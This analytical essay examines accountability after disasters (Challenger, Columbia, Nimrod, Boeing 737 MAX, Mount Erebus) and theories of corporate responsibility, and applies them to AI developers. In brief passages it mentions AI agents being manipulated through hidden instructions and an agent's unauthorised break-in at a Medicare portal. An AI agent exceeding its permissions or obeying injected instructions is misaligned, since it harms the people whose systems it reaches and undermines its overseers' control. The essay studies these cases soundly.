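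The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. NASA made many of the changes the 1986 commission recommended, but managers under pressure to save money later undid them by cutting safety staff and handing more work to contractors. This is evidence that reforms based on a systemic diagnosis can lapse once budgets tighten, although the 1986 commission also put much of its emphasis on bad decisions by managers.

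The board's agreement with Vaughan does not independently confirm her theory. Its chairman read her book two weeks after the accident, and she later joined the board's staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two disasters (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*). But the investigators also collected their own evidence, including evidence that schedule pressure had affected decisions about the foam.

That chapter states that studying the context of decisions "does not mean that individuals are not responsible and accountable". In private, the investigators were gentler. They thought any manager in Linda Ham's position would have turned down the request for images, and one described her as "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time". NASA had already moved her to a lesser job. Vaughan's draft included a sentence saying that responsibility reached higher than Ham and two other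 middle managers, but the board cut it. The published report still holds leaders responsible for an organisation's culture and says the White House and Congress should accept their share.

The board's systemic inquiry also exposed a NASA decision-making procedure that diffused accountability. The pre-launch review required the signatures of everyone responsible, which, the board wrote, "in effect renders no one accountable".

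When a congressional committee questioned Vaughan, one person asked whether criminal charges were appropriate. Another became angry when she explained that Congress's budgets had contributed to the accident. She concluded that they "wanted heads to roll, but not their own". These politicians, at least, found a structural explanation more threatening than one that blamed a few managers.

NASA's head promised to "fully comply" with the Columbia accident report. By October 2003, an administrator was telling senior staff that headquarters was working out what it would mean to "legally comply" instead. But when a large piece of foam came off again in July 2005, during the first flight after the accident, NASA grounded the fleet for almost a year. The grounding is better evidence of change than the lack of another fatal accident before the shuttle retired in 2011, because 87 missions had also passed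 without one between Challenger and Columbia.

### An inquiry that named people

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its report, the Nimrod Review, in 2009. He described a failure of leadership, culture and priorities, made worse by years of cost-cutting and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, and drew parallels with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. He also criticised the ministry, two companies and ten named individuals, including senior officers.

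Much of Haddon-Cave's criticism concerned the safety case, a document meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that they were under control. The people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, much as NASA had reasoned about the O-rings. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave thought the shared assumption explained the poor work, but he still held people responsible for that work. He also held BAE's leaders responsible for failing to create an adequate safety culture.

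Naming people was easier in this case because particular organisations had taken on a definite task and done it badly. Naming them also didn't prevent structural reform, since the government responded by creating a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The review therefore suggests that investigators can both explain a system and judge the people in it.

### Is "it was normal there" an excuse?

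Vaughan's own comparisons are the best reason to reject the idea that no one is culpable for conduct that was normal where it happened. She cites a study of executives at makers of heavy electrical equipment who fixed prices together and saw this as normal in their industry, even though they knew it was illegal. She also cites Hannah Arendt's book on the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. Normality can explain how people do serious wrong without feeling that it is unusual, but it does not make the conduct acceptable.

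An organization's structure can still reduce someone's blame by affecting what they knew or could reasonably have questioned, which varied a good deal among the people involved in the Challenger launch.

| Group | Part in setting the norm | Warning | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's top administrators | Promised frequent, cheap flights | A safety panel told them in 1985 to stop treating the shuttle as operational; they saw only short summaries of the O-ring problem | Could slow the schedule |
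| NASA's booster managers | Accepted erosion and waived the launch constraint | Knew the history and heard the engineers' objection | Could seek a delay |
| Thiokol's managers | Supported earlier flights despite erosion | Heard their own engineers object | Could keep the advice not to launch |
| Thiokol's engineers | Wrote analyses that accepted earlier erosion | Knew about the near-failure in January 1985 | Could object, but had no vote |

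The engineers helped create the norm, but they also tried to stop the launch. The managers who overruled them knew nearly as much and had more power. A delay would have been embarrassing and expensive, but would not have endangered anyone.

The top administrators knew less about the O-rings, but they had more influence over what everyone else considered normal. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster that sank was expensive and eroded O-rings had no "serious economic consequences". A subordinate can reasonably say that anyone in the job would have set the same priorities. That excuse is weaker for the leaders who designed both the job and the reviews that kept them poorly informed.

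### Drift in AI development

Writers on AI have begun to use Vaughan's concept. In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies were normalising the use of AI agents that attackers can manipulate with hidden instructions, and were mistaking the lack of a serious attack for security. His warning is reasonable, but he argues by analogy with NASA and does not reconstruct a company's internal decisions. Carlucci and colleagues worry that small exceptions could add up to a much looser access policy, but they are hypothesising about a generic developer.

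Documented unsafe practices are not necessarily cases of normalization. Uber supervised its test drivers poorly before the Tempe crash, but that differs from repeatedly investigating a warning and officially accepting it. The testing that led to the Hugging Face hack was reportedly not unusual, which better fits the idea of a shared norm. But to confirm normalization, outsiders would need to see the company's original limits, each departure from them and the reasons for accepting it.

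Vaughan could trace the drift at NASA because she had more than 122,000 pages of its documents. AI developers have published nothing comparable. A developer could make any drift easier to spot by comparing each new exception with the original limit, rather than the last exception, and by recording who approved it.

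## Who was held to account for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the FAA and others. The records show who approved the most dangerous design change, and when. Yet only one person stood trial, a pilot well below the executives who ran the programme, and a jury acquitted him.

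### Why one bad sensor was enough

Both aircraft crashed after software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric trim switches, but this also reset MCAS, which could then activate again.

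The first crash was in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by the country's transport safety committee, traces it to a sensor that Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had probably miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. A mechanic fitted the sensor to a Lion Air MAX the day before the crash and did not record the results of the test that should have caught the error. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down until the captain used the cutout switches to shut off electric power to the stabilizer, after an off-duty pilot in the spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The crew landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

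The crew who took the aircraft the next morning therefore did not know what had worked. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up, then handed over to the first officer without explaining how difficult this was. The first officer, whose training records had noted trouble handling the aircraft, did not trim enough, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

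On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

Both crashes began with a false sensor reading, but it could do so much damage only because of earlier decisions about the software. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is milder than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. This rating exempted Boeing from the more rigorous failure analysis that, according to the KNKT, could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. Boeing's simulator tests also left out repeated activations and an activation that moved the stabilizer as far as MCAS could.

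Boeing had some evidence that pilots might not respond to MCAS quickly enough. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

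Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from their manual. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors was supposed to be standard, but it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told its customers only after the first crash.

Boeing had a financial reason to make the MAX seem as much like the previous 737 as possible. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft, or between $200 million and nearly $400 million in total. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

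A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with that plan. The FAA delegates much of its checking to such representatives, who work for the manufacturer but are supposed to act for the regulator. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure".

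### Three investigations

In keeping with Annex 13, the KNKT did not set out to blame anyone, and it warned that its report might mislead people who used it for any purpose other than preventing accidents. It listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them, and made recommendations to seven parties: Lion Air, its maintenance company, the air traffic service, Xtra, Boeing and the Indonesian and American regulators. It named these organisations freely in its findings. But in the first contributing factor, it wrote that "assumptions were made about flight crew response" without stating who made them. A reader has to go back to the findings to learn that Boeing did, following FAA guidance. Critics who think systemic reports hide responsibility could cite that sentence as an example.

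The House committee found that on 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its failure analyses afterwards. Hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

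Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers but did not supervise them. He explained that in one sense none of the engineers worked for him, but in another "all of them worked for me". The committee concluded that this reporting structure contributed to a lack of accountability.

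The committee was just as specific about the regulator, the FAA. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A year later, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details of that analysis.

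Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason for caution about its harsher judgements, such as the claim that Boeing had captured its regulator, but it matters less for the dates and approvals, which come largely from Boeing's emails and from interviews with the people involved.

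Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau took a narrower view. Its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave MCAS alone as the probable cause. American and French investigators responded by publishing separate comments, which Flightradar24 calls highly unusual. The American agency, the NTSB (2022), released its comments itself because the Ethiopians had left them out of the report. It disagreed about why the sensor had failed and thought a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. In further comments, it added that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

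In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said the Ethiopian investigators' focus on Boeing left too little explanation of why the crew had not responded effectively. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the investigators belonged to its transport ministry, so a report that looked only at the manufacturer was convenient for the government. That doesn't make the report's main finding wrong. If a repair error caused one false reading and a bird caused the other, the aircraft's dependence on a single sensor looks even worse.

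### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to certain terms. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. It did not admit to a crime in designing MCAS.

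NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* lists $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a $243.6 million penalty. The airlines, which are Boeing's customers, received about 70% of the money, and only about a tenth was a penalty.

Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. According to a summary by PubKGroup, they reasoned that the misconduct was not pervasive because specific individuals seemed to have concealed the information. The House committee had published its much wider account four months earlier. Here, a focus on individuals rather than the system helped to protect the company.

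The victims' families challenged the agreement, which they had not helped negotiate. In October 2022, federal judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the people killed were crime victims under federal law because the conspiracy had contributed directly to their deaths. But he later declined to undo the agreement.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's 2021 agreement ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department determined that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors offered the company a trial or a guilty plea, and it agreed to plead guilty and pay a further $243.6 million, Fortune (2024) reported. O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, objecting to its process for choosing a monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising the monitor.

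In May 2025 the department changed course and agreed in principle not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the families, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it. The families asked an appeals court to overturn his decision. Boeing had admitted to the conspiracy and agreed to plead guilty, but the dismissal left it without a conviction.

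### Investors, families and Congress

In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled investors about MCAS after the crashes. Neither admitted wrongdoing. Boeing had dismissed Muilenburg in 2019, and he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million.

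Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety or engineering experience and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. The suit was about what the board should have known, which was largely outside the criminal case.

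Most of the families settled their lawsuits privately. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating relatives of those who died in the Ethiopian crash, and in return they gave up claims for punitive damages. The first verdict in these suits came in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded about $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, who had worked for the United Nations.

Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine the manufacturer's supervisors who interfere with them. These changes closely match the gaps the investigators had found.

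| Target | Main consequences | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Boeing made two agreements with prosecutors, paid a securities penalty and compensated airlines and families; Xtra lost its repair certificate | No conviction of Boeing |
| Individuals | A jury acquitted Forkner; Muilenburg lost his job and paid $1 million | No executive faced a criminal trial |
| Regulator | Congress gave the FAA more control over manufacturers' representatives | No FAA official faced charges |
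| Design and training | Boeing redesigned MCAS and added training; Congress required fuller disclosure | Manufacturers still do much of the certification work |

Boeing says the new MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Each change corrects a weakness in the original design, and could be made without first deciding how much blame Boeing, the FAA, Lion Air and the pilots each deserved.

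Xtra, a small supplier, was punished the most quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the KNKT published its report. The FAA found that Xtra had kept inadequate records for years and had not shown that it had suitable equipment or qualified staff. The KNKT also criticised the FAA's local office for accepting Xtra's substitute test equipment without noticing that there were no written instructions for using it, but the FAA faced no comparable penalty.

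### Why only Forkner stood trial

Forkner's job was to deal with the FAA group that set training requirements. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS could activate at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors alleged that he then hid what he had learned. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted him of all the charges it considered, according to a note on the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

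The people who had approved the design were much harder to prosecute. The KNKT concluded that the design's reliance on a single sensor had met all certification requirements. The House committee accepted that Boeing had not been required to disclose the ten-second test, and that its representatives had not broken FAA rules every time they stayed silent. Fraud requires intent to deceive, so prosecutors looked for someone who had misled the FAA rather than whoever had made the most dangerous decision. Forkner had dealt directly with the agency and written incriminating messages.

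The division of work at Boeing also protected executives. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, but Teal could say he did not know about its most dangerous features. By Thompson's standard, that is a poor excuse, because a chief engineer who approves giving software more power over the stabilizer can ask what triggers it and what happens if the trigger is wrong. Failing to ask may be a serious fault even if it is not fraud.

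Forkner had not designed MCAS, and he made a convenient defendant for much the same reasons that an operator can become a moral crumple zone. But in 2017 he talked at least one airline out of simulator training, and he boasted to a colleague that his efforts saved Boeing a "sick amount" of money. The committee also found that Boeing had given his team an award for its work on the reduced training. His conduct and the company's incentives both help explain what happened, but a jury deciding whether one man had committed fraud could do little about the incentives.

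The House committee named two executives and showed what they had approved. Its systemic findings did not prevent anyone from prosecuting them. They avoided trial because the law did not clearly make their decisions criminal and because prosecutors chose a narrow case. As after the Tempe crash, a wider inquiry did not lead prosecutors to charge anyone more senior, but the committee's report made it easier to identify who should have asked which question.

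### What a comparable record for AI would need

To reconstruct an AI accident in this much detail, investigators would need legal power to demand records and interview staff. Indonesia's investigators had that power by statute. The House committee could require answers from companies and officials, but after 17 months it complained that the FAA still had not produced everything it had requested. The EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and demand information from their developers, but its main job is to enforce the AI Act, not to investigate accidents and publish its findings.

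They would also need evidence that the developer could not alter or discard. The Lion Air flight recorder captured the 21-degree difference between the sensors, and accident protocols require airlines to seal an aircraft's maintenance records immediately after a crash. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff broke this rule by opening the records the day after its crash. A similar rule for AI would have to preserve the model version involved, its instructions and permissions, and the log of its actions. Records of who approved the model's release would be at least as useful, because Boeing's approval records linked the redesign to Leverkuhn and Teal.

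Finally, AI would need a body that certifies systems before use and can withdraw them. The FAA had approved a design that included the sensor alert, so it could later say that Boeing had been required to deliver aircraft with the alert working. Without an approved design, an AI developer could more easily describe a missing safeguard as a product decision. Certification also made the fraud charge possible, because Boeing's employees had deceived an agency whose approval the company needed.

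A drawback of certification is that both Boeing and the FAA could defend the MAX as compliant with the rules. An AI regulator would probably also depend on developers' employees for much of its technical knowledge. It would need a rule that results like the ten-second test go straight to the regulator, and protection for employees who report them.

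## Can a company be responsible when no employee is?

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing paid billions of dollars and a jury acquitted the only person tried. Most people would still say that Boeing did wrong. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, calls the company "plausibly culpable" for deceiving the FAA. Philosophers disagree about whether such a statement is true of the company itself or is shorthand for what some of its employees did.

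A standard example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that its operator, Townsend Thoresen, was sloppy at every level. But nobody could show that any individual's legal responsibility matched the harm, and the law did not treat the company as something that could be responsible. List (2019) writes in *Group Responsibility* that the sinking was in effect handled like a natural disaster.

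Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed the best-known theory of group agents, think that some organisations can be responsible over and above their members. But List warns that a responsibility gap can be undesirable without there being a guilty company to fill it. If pedestrians happen to converge on a street in a way nobody could have foreseen, and some are hurt in the crush, perhaps no one is to blame. Anyone who wants to blame the ferry company must first show that it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

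### What makes a company an agent

List defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals. He accepts that even a thermostat can meet this definition in a minimal way. A crowd does not meet it, and neither do two people carrying a sofa downstairs, because their individual intentions explain everything they do together. He argues that companies, courts and states do qualify, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what these bodies do without treating them as having aims and beliefs. In his view, if a good explanation cannot do without a description, we have a provisional reason to think the description is true.

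The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies are agents because of how they make decisions. Fourie (2026) summarises his view in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, writing that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine the acts of many individuals into a decision of the company.

A sceptic could answer that "the company wanted to cut costs" is only a convenient summary, and that a patient investigator could replace it with names and dates, as the House committee often did for Boeing. List and Pettit's best reply is that the judgments a group acts on can differ from those of its members, even when everyone votes honestly.

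### A release that most of the board opposed

Suppose an AI developer has a three-person release board. The company's policy is to release a model if it has passed its tests and the safeguards are ready, and otherwise to hold it back.

| Member | Did the model pass its tests? | Are the safeguards ready? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
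| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's majority views conflict even though each member is consistent. For each requirement, a majority believes it is met, but a majority also believes the company should not release the model. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the board votes only on whether to release the model, it holds the model back but cannot give a reason that a majority accepts. If it votes on the two requirements and follows the policy, it releases a model that two of its three members would have held back.

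Voting on each requirement separately can even produce a result that every voter rejects. List describes a court with three judges and three requirements for liability. Each judge thinks a different requirement has not been met, so all three would reject liability. But each requirement passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on the requirements must find the defendant liable. In the same way, a release board with a third requirement, such as that the company can withdraw the model quickly, could release a model that every member thought it should hold back.

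Changing the voting rule does not fully remove the difficulty. List reports a general result that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on every one of several connected questions and keep its judgments consistent. Sometimes it has to adopt a view that most of its members reject. This is the main reason he and Pettit give for denying that a group's responsibility always reduces to that of its members.

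The example shows less clearly that nobody on the board is to blame. Both requirements passed by one vote, so any member could have stopped the release by changing a single answer, though B would have had to say that the model failed tests B believed it had passed. If the safeguards were not ready, A and C got that question wrong, perhaps carelessly. All three could also see that their answers would lead to a release, and could have asked for a delay. Whoever wrote the procedure chose one that allows a model to be released even when most of the people checking it object. Given the severe risks, they could easily have written a rule that any "no" blocks the release.

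### Testing an AI developer

In his 2007 paper *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit proposed three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge what is at stake, and have enough control to act on its judgment. List uses nearly the same conditions but adds that the group must have the relevant information or reasonable access to it.

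The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal showed that it matters whether an AI developer lets its agents use the live internet.

Large developers can probably also judge what is at stake. They employ safety staff and publish frameworks for assessing risk. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) counts ethics committees and compliance departments as signs that a company can make moral judgments and act on them. Pettit calls such a group "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge it with reasons and expect reasons in return. A committee that managers routinely ignore would be weaker evidence. As for information, OpenAI could have found the Medicare breach sooner by searching its own logs.

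Control is more complicated. On List's account, a company has control over an action if it could have chosen differently and the action resulted from its own judgment rather than chance. A developer can postpone a release, even if competition makes that expensive. It has less control over what an agent later does on someone else's server, where its behavior is harder to predict. Matthias would say that this unpredictability relieves the manufacturer of responsibility, but List doubts that unpredictability alone is enough. A developer therefore seems to meet all three conditions for its decision to deploy an agent, but meets them less clearly for each of the agent's later actions.

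Under these conditions, a company too badly organised to form a moral judgment would not be fit to be held responsible, and the ferry company might have been one. List proposes that regulators license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. A company without such procedures would not have been allowed to run a ferry. This would help with future operators, but the victims of an existing one could still hold responsible only the individuals who let it decay.

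### Mount Erebus

*The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility* (French, 1984) offers a different way of holding a company responsible for a harm it never intended. Its example is the crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight in Antarctica on 28 November 1979.

The captain, Jim Collins, had received the route's coordinates at a briefing 19 days earlier, and he plotted them on a map the night before the flight. The route ran down the middle of McMurdo Sound, over flat terrain, with the 12,450-foot Mount Erebus about 27 miles to the east. About six hours before departure, the airline's staff changed the last set of coordinates in the computer. The new route led straight at the mountain, and nobody told the crew. The air was clear, but light from the overcast on unbroken snow probably produced a whiteout, which makes even steep slopes look flat. The aircraft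 hit the mountain at about 1,500 feet, killing all 257 people on board.

Air New Zealand blamed the crash on pilot error. The Royal Commission that investigated it listed ten factors, each necessary for it to happen, but singled out the airline's failure to tell the crew that it had changed their route. The operations manager who had probably ordered the change did not know about the other conditions that made it deadly. The commission therefore attributed the mistake less to individuals than to "incompetent administrative airline procedures". The division that changed the route kept no written records of its decisions, and the chief executive testified that he had always run the airline by word of mouth.

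French accepted that the airline had caused the crash, but he did not think this made it morally responsible, because nobody had intended a crash and the board could not easily have foreseen one. He thought its responsibility depended on what it did next. Under his principle of responsive adjustment, someone who causes harm unintentionally becomes morally responsible for it if they then choose to carry on in ways likely to cause it again. He gives the example of a man who gets drunk once and drives onto a neighbour's property. We may excuse the man if he changes his habits, but if he deliberately goes back to the pub to get drunk again, the first occasion no longer looks out of character and we can blame him for that too.

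French says that Air New Zealand stopped its Antarctic flights, but that by 1984 it had not reformed the procedures for all its other flights. It continued to defend those procedures and blame the pilot. French concluded that the airline was morally responsible for the crash. He contrasts it with the Australian branch of Sharp, which had falsely advertised that a standards body approved its microwave ovens. The sales manager had not known the claim was false, because the company did not have technical staff check its advertisements. Sharp introduced these checks after a prosecution, and French thinks this was enough to clear it of moral responsibility.

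It is odd to make a company's responsibility for a crash in 1979 depend on what it did in 1981. French says only that the later choice affirms the earlier act, not that it makes the act intentional. A simpler view is that refusing to reform is a second wrong, which may be worse than the first. French's principle is also too lenient if used alone. Uber's reforms after the crash in Tempe, for example, do not excuse it for having its safety drivers work alone before the crash. Negligence covers cases like this, where the company should have known better at the time.

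For AI developers, the principle is most useful after a first incident that surprised everyone. Outsiders may never learn what a company's managers foresaw, but they can often find out whether the company changed the procedure that failed. They would have to keep checking, because a company can undo its reforms, as NASA did with many it made after Challenger.

### Can only people be guilty?

Individualists reject all of this. Soon after the Second World War, during debates about the guilt of the German people, the philosopher H. D. Lewis argued that respecting individual dignity means accepting that only individuals act and answer for their actions. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez made a more detailed case against corporate guilt. In Fourie's summary, he argues that a company's actions always begin with its members, and that the company only carries out and shapes their intentions.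 People have conscious minds in which intentions literally exist. We can speak of a company as if it had intentions, and the law may treat it that way, but neither makes the intentions real.

List replies that a company can depend on its members to act without its actions being theirs. A person cannot act without muscles and a visual cortex, but nobody holds the cortex responsible for what the person does. List acknowledges that the comparison is weak in one respect, since employees, unlike body parts, are agents and can refuse.

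List largely agrees with Velasquez about consciousness: he thinks companies are almost certainly not conscious, and concludes that they have no rights of their own, only those that are useful to people. But he does not think responsibility requires consciousness, so a company can owe us things without mattering for its own sake. Whether we can blame a company then depends largely on what blame is for. A company can explain itself, apologise, pay and reform, but if blame also requires the ability to feel remorse, we can only blame people.

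This disagreement has little effect on who pays, since Velasquez allows that the law may treat a company as if it had intentions. It does affect how we assign blame when the wrongdoing of individuals doesn't account for all of the harm. An individualist must then either accept that nobody is to blame for the rest or expect more of the people involved. Expecting more is often reasonable. For example, someone who joins a release board could have a duty to notice when the board's procedure is about to produce a result that its members reject.

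### Directors, staff and shareholders

The theory does not require excusing directors when the company is blamed, though a more practical fear is that they will use the company's responsibility to avoid their own. List also holds individuals responsible, to the extent that they knowingly and voluntarily played certain roles in what the group did. At an AI developer, these would include the manager who carried out the release, the directors and owners who authorised it, and the executives who designed the approval process. He also counts regulators among those who can play the authorising role. The company's responsibility does not reduce that of these individuals, whose shares need not add up to the company's. The Nimrod Review, for example, criticised both organisations and named individuals for the same loss.

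The danger comes more from prosecutors' incentives. Managers can spend the company's money to end a case against it, whereas a trial of executives is slow and may fail. Boeing's agreements with the Justice Department are an example. A prosecutor who has settled with a company can still charge individuals, but may feel less pressure to.

Punishing a company can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Joel Feinberg's four arrangements for holding a group liable. In one, the whole group is liable although only some members are at fault. In another, the fault belongs to the group and cannot be divided among its members. Either way, a fine comes out of money that innocent shareholders and employees depend on.

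This is not very troubling for shareholders, who invested for profit and accepted the risk of a loss. Paying towards a fine does not mean they are guilty. Employees have a better complaint, because a cleaner laid off after a large fine had no say in the release and no share of the gains. As an alternative to fines, List mentions restrictions on what a company may do. A ban on one kind of deployment would at least target the activity that caused the harm, though it could also lead to layoffs. But sparing the company altogether would leave the loss with the people it injured, who had even less say in the release.

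### Blaming the company for what its AI did

Fourie writes that the unauthorised actions in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have not been attributed to anyone, including the companies and the developers who set up the tests. This is somewhat overstated, since Australia's Prime Minister publicly criticised OpenAI over the Medicare breach. But his complaints were about how OpenAI reported the breach, and they don't settle who was responsible for it.

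List thinks the theory of group agents can help, because a company is already a kind of artificial agent, made of people instead of electronics. If a company can be responsible, he sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently capable AI system could not be. List (2025) adds in *Can AI systems have free will?* that such a system could have free will in a practical sense if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between real alternatives and controls what it does. It would still need the capacity for moral judgment before anyone could hold it responsible.

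He also notes that a company's decisions consist of what its members do, while an AI system's makers only cause it to be the way it is, somewhat as parents do with a child who grows up. He would therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system was fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives took full responsibility for it. Otherwise, companies could delegate their riskiest decisions to AI and then say that "the algorithm did it".

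*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer of liability fills a responsibility gap only where there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This seems right about blame, because signing a contract can commit someone to pay without making them guilty of anything.

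Taylor is also doubtful. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, he finds that existing models of collective responsibility either do not fit the use of AI in high-stakes decisions or identify a responsibility too weak to remove the problems of having nobody to blame. Wood (2024) replied that one or more people will almost always be responsible for deciding to deploy autonomous weapons and for what follows. The same is usually true of a commercial AI agent, because somebody had to approve it, so the approval is a better starting point for finding who is responsible than the agent's last action.

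*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes creating new companies called "A-corps". Each would represent a set of AI agents, from a single copy of a model to a coalition of different ones, so that an injured person could trace the agents to a responsible human. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that if AI systems had legal personality of their own, developers might program autonomy into a system and then disclaim control of it. A-corps would need to keep developers from using them to avoid responsibility in the same way.

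Grouping decisions under one company does not always create a party that could have prevented the harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) models three factories that can pollute three lakes. Putting the first two under one company leaves a responsibility gap, because the fish can still die even though no one had a sure way to save them. A different grouping removes the gap. Whoever sets up an A-corp would similarly have to ask whether it controls enough of the agents to stop them.

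### AI systems as members of the company

Storrs-Fox expects future companies to have artificial engineers, inspectors and managers alongside human ones. He thinks a company can understand moral considerations because its human members do, and that current and near-future AI systems probably cannot. A mixed company keeps this understanding as long as some people remain. But it is culpable for an action only if it could apply this understanding to that action, which requires people in the right positions.

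Suppose an AI system replaces C on the release board. A and B can still object that a release would be wrong, so the company can still be culpable. If AI systems replace all three members, and the nearest human only reads a weekly summary, then on this view the company may not be culpable for the release. The company would then benefit from removing people from its most dangerous decisions. Storrs-Fox answers that regulators and company leaders should make sure people hold the right roles, although he has yet to specify which ones. The executives could still be blamed for their decision to automate the board.

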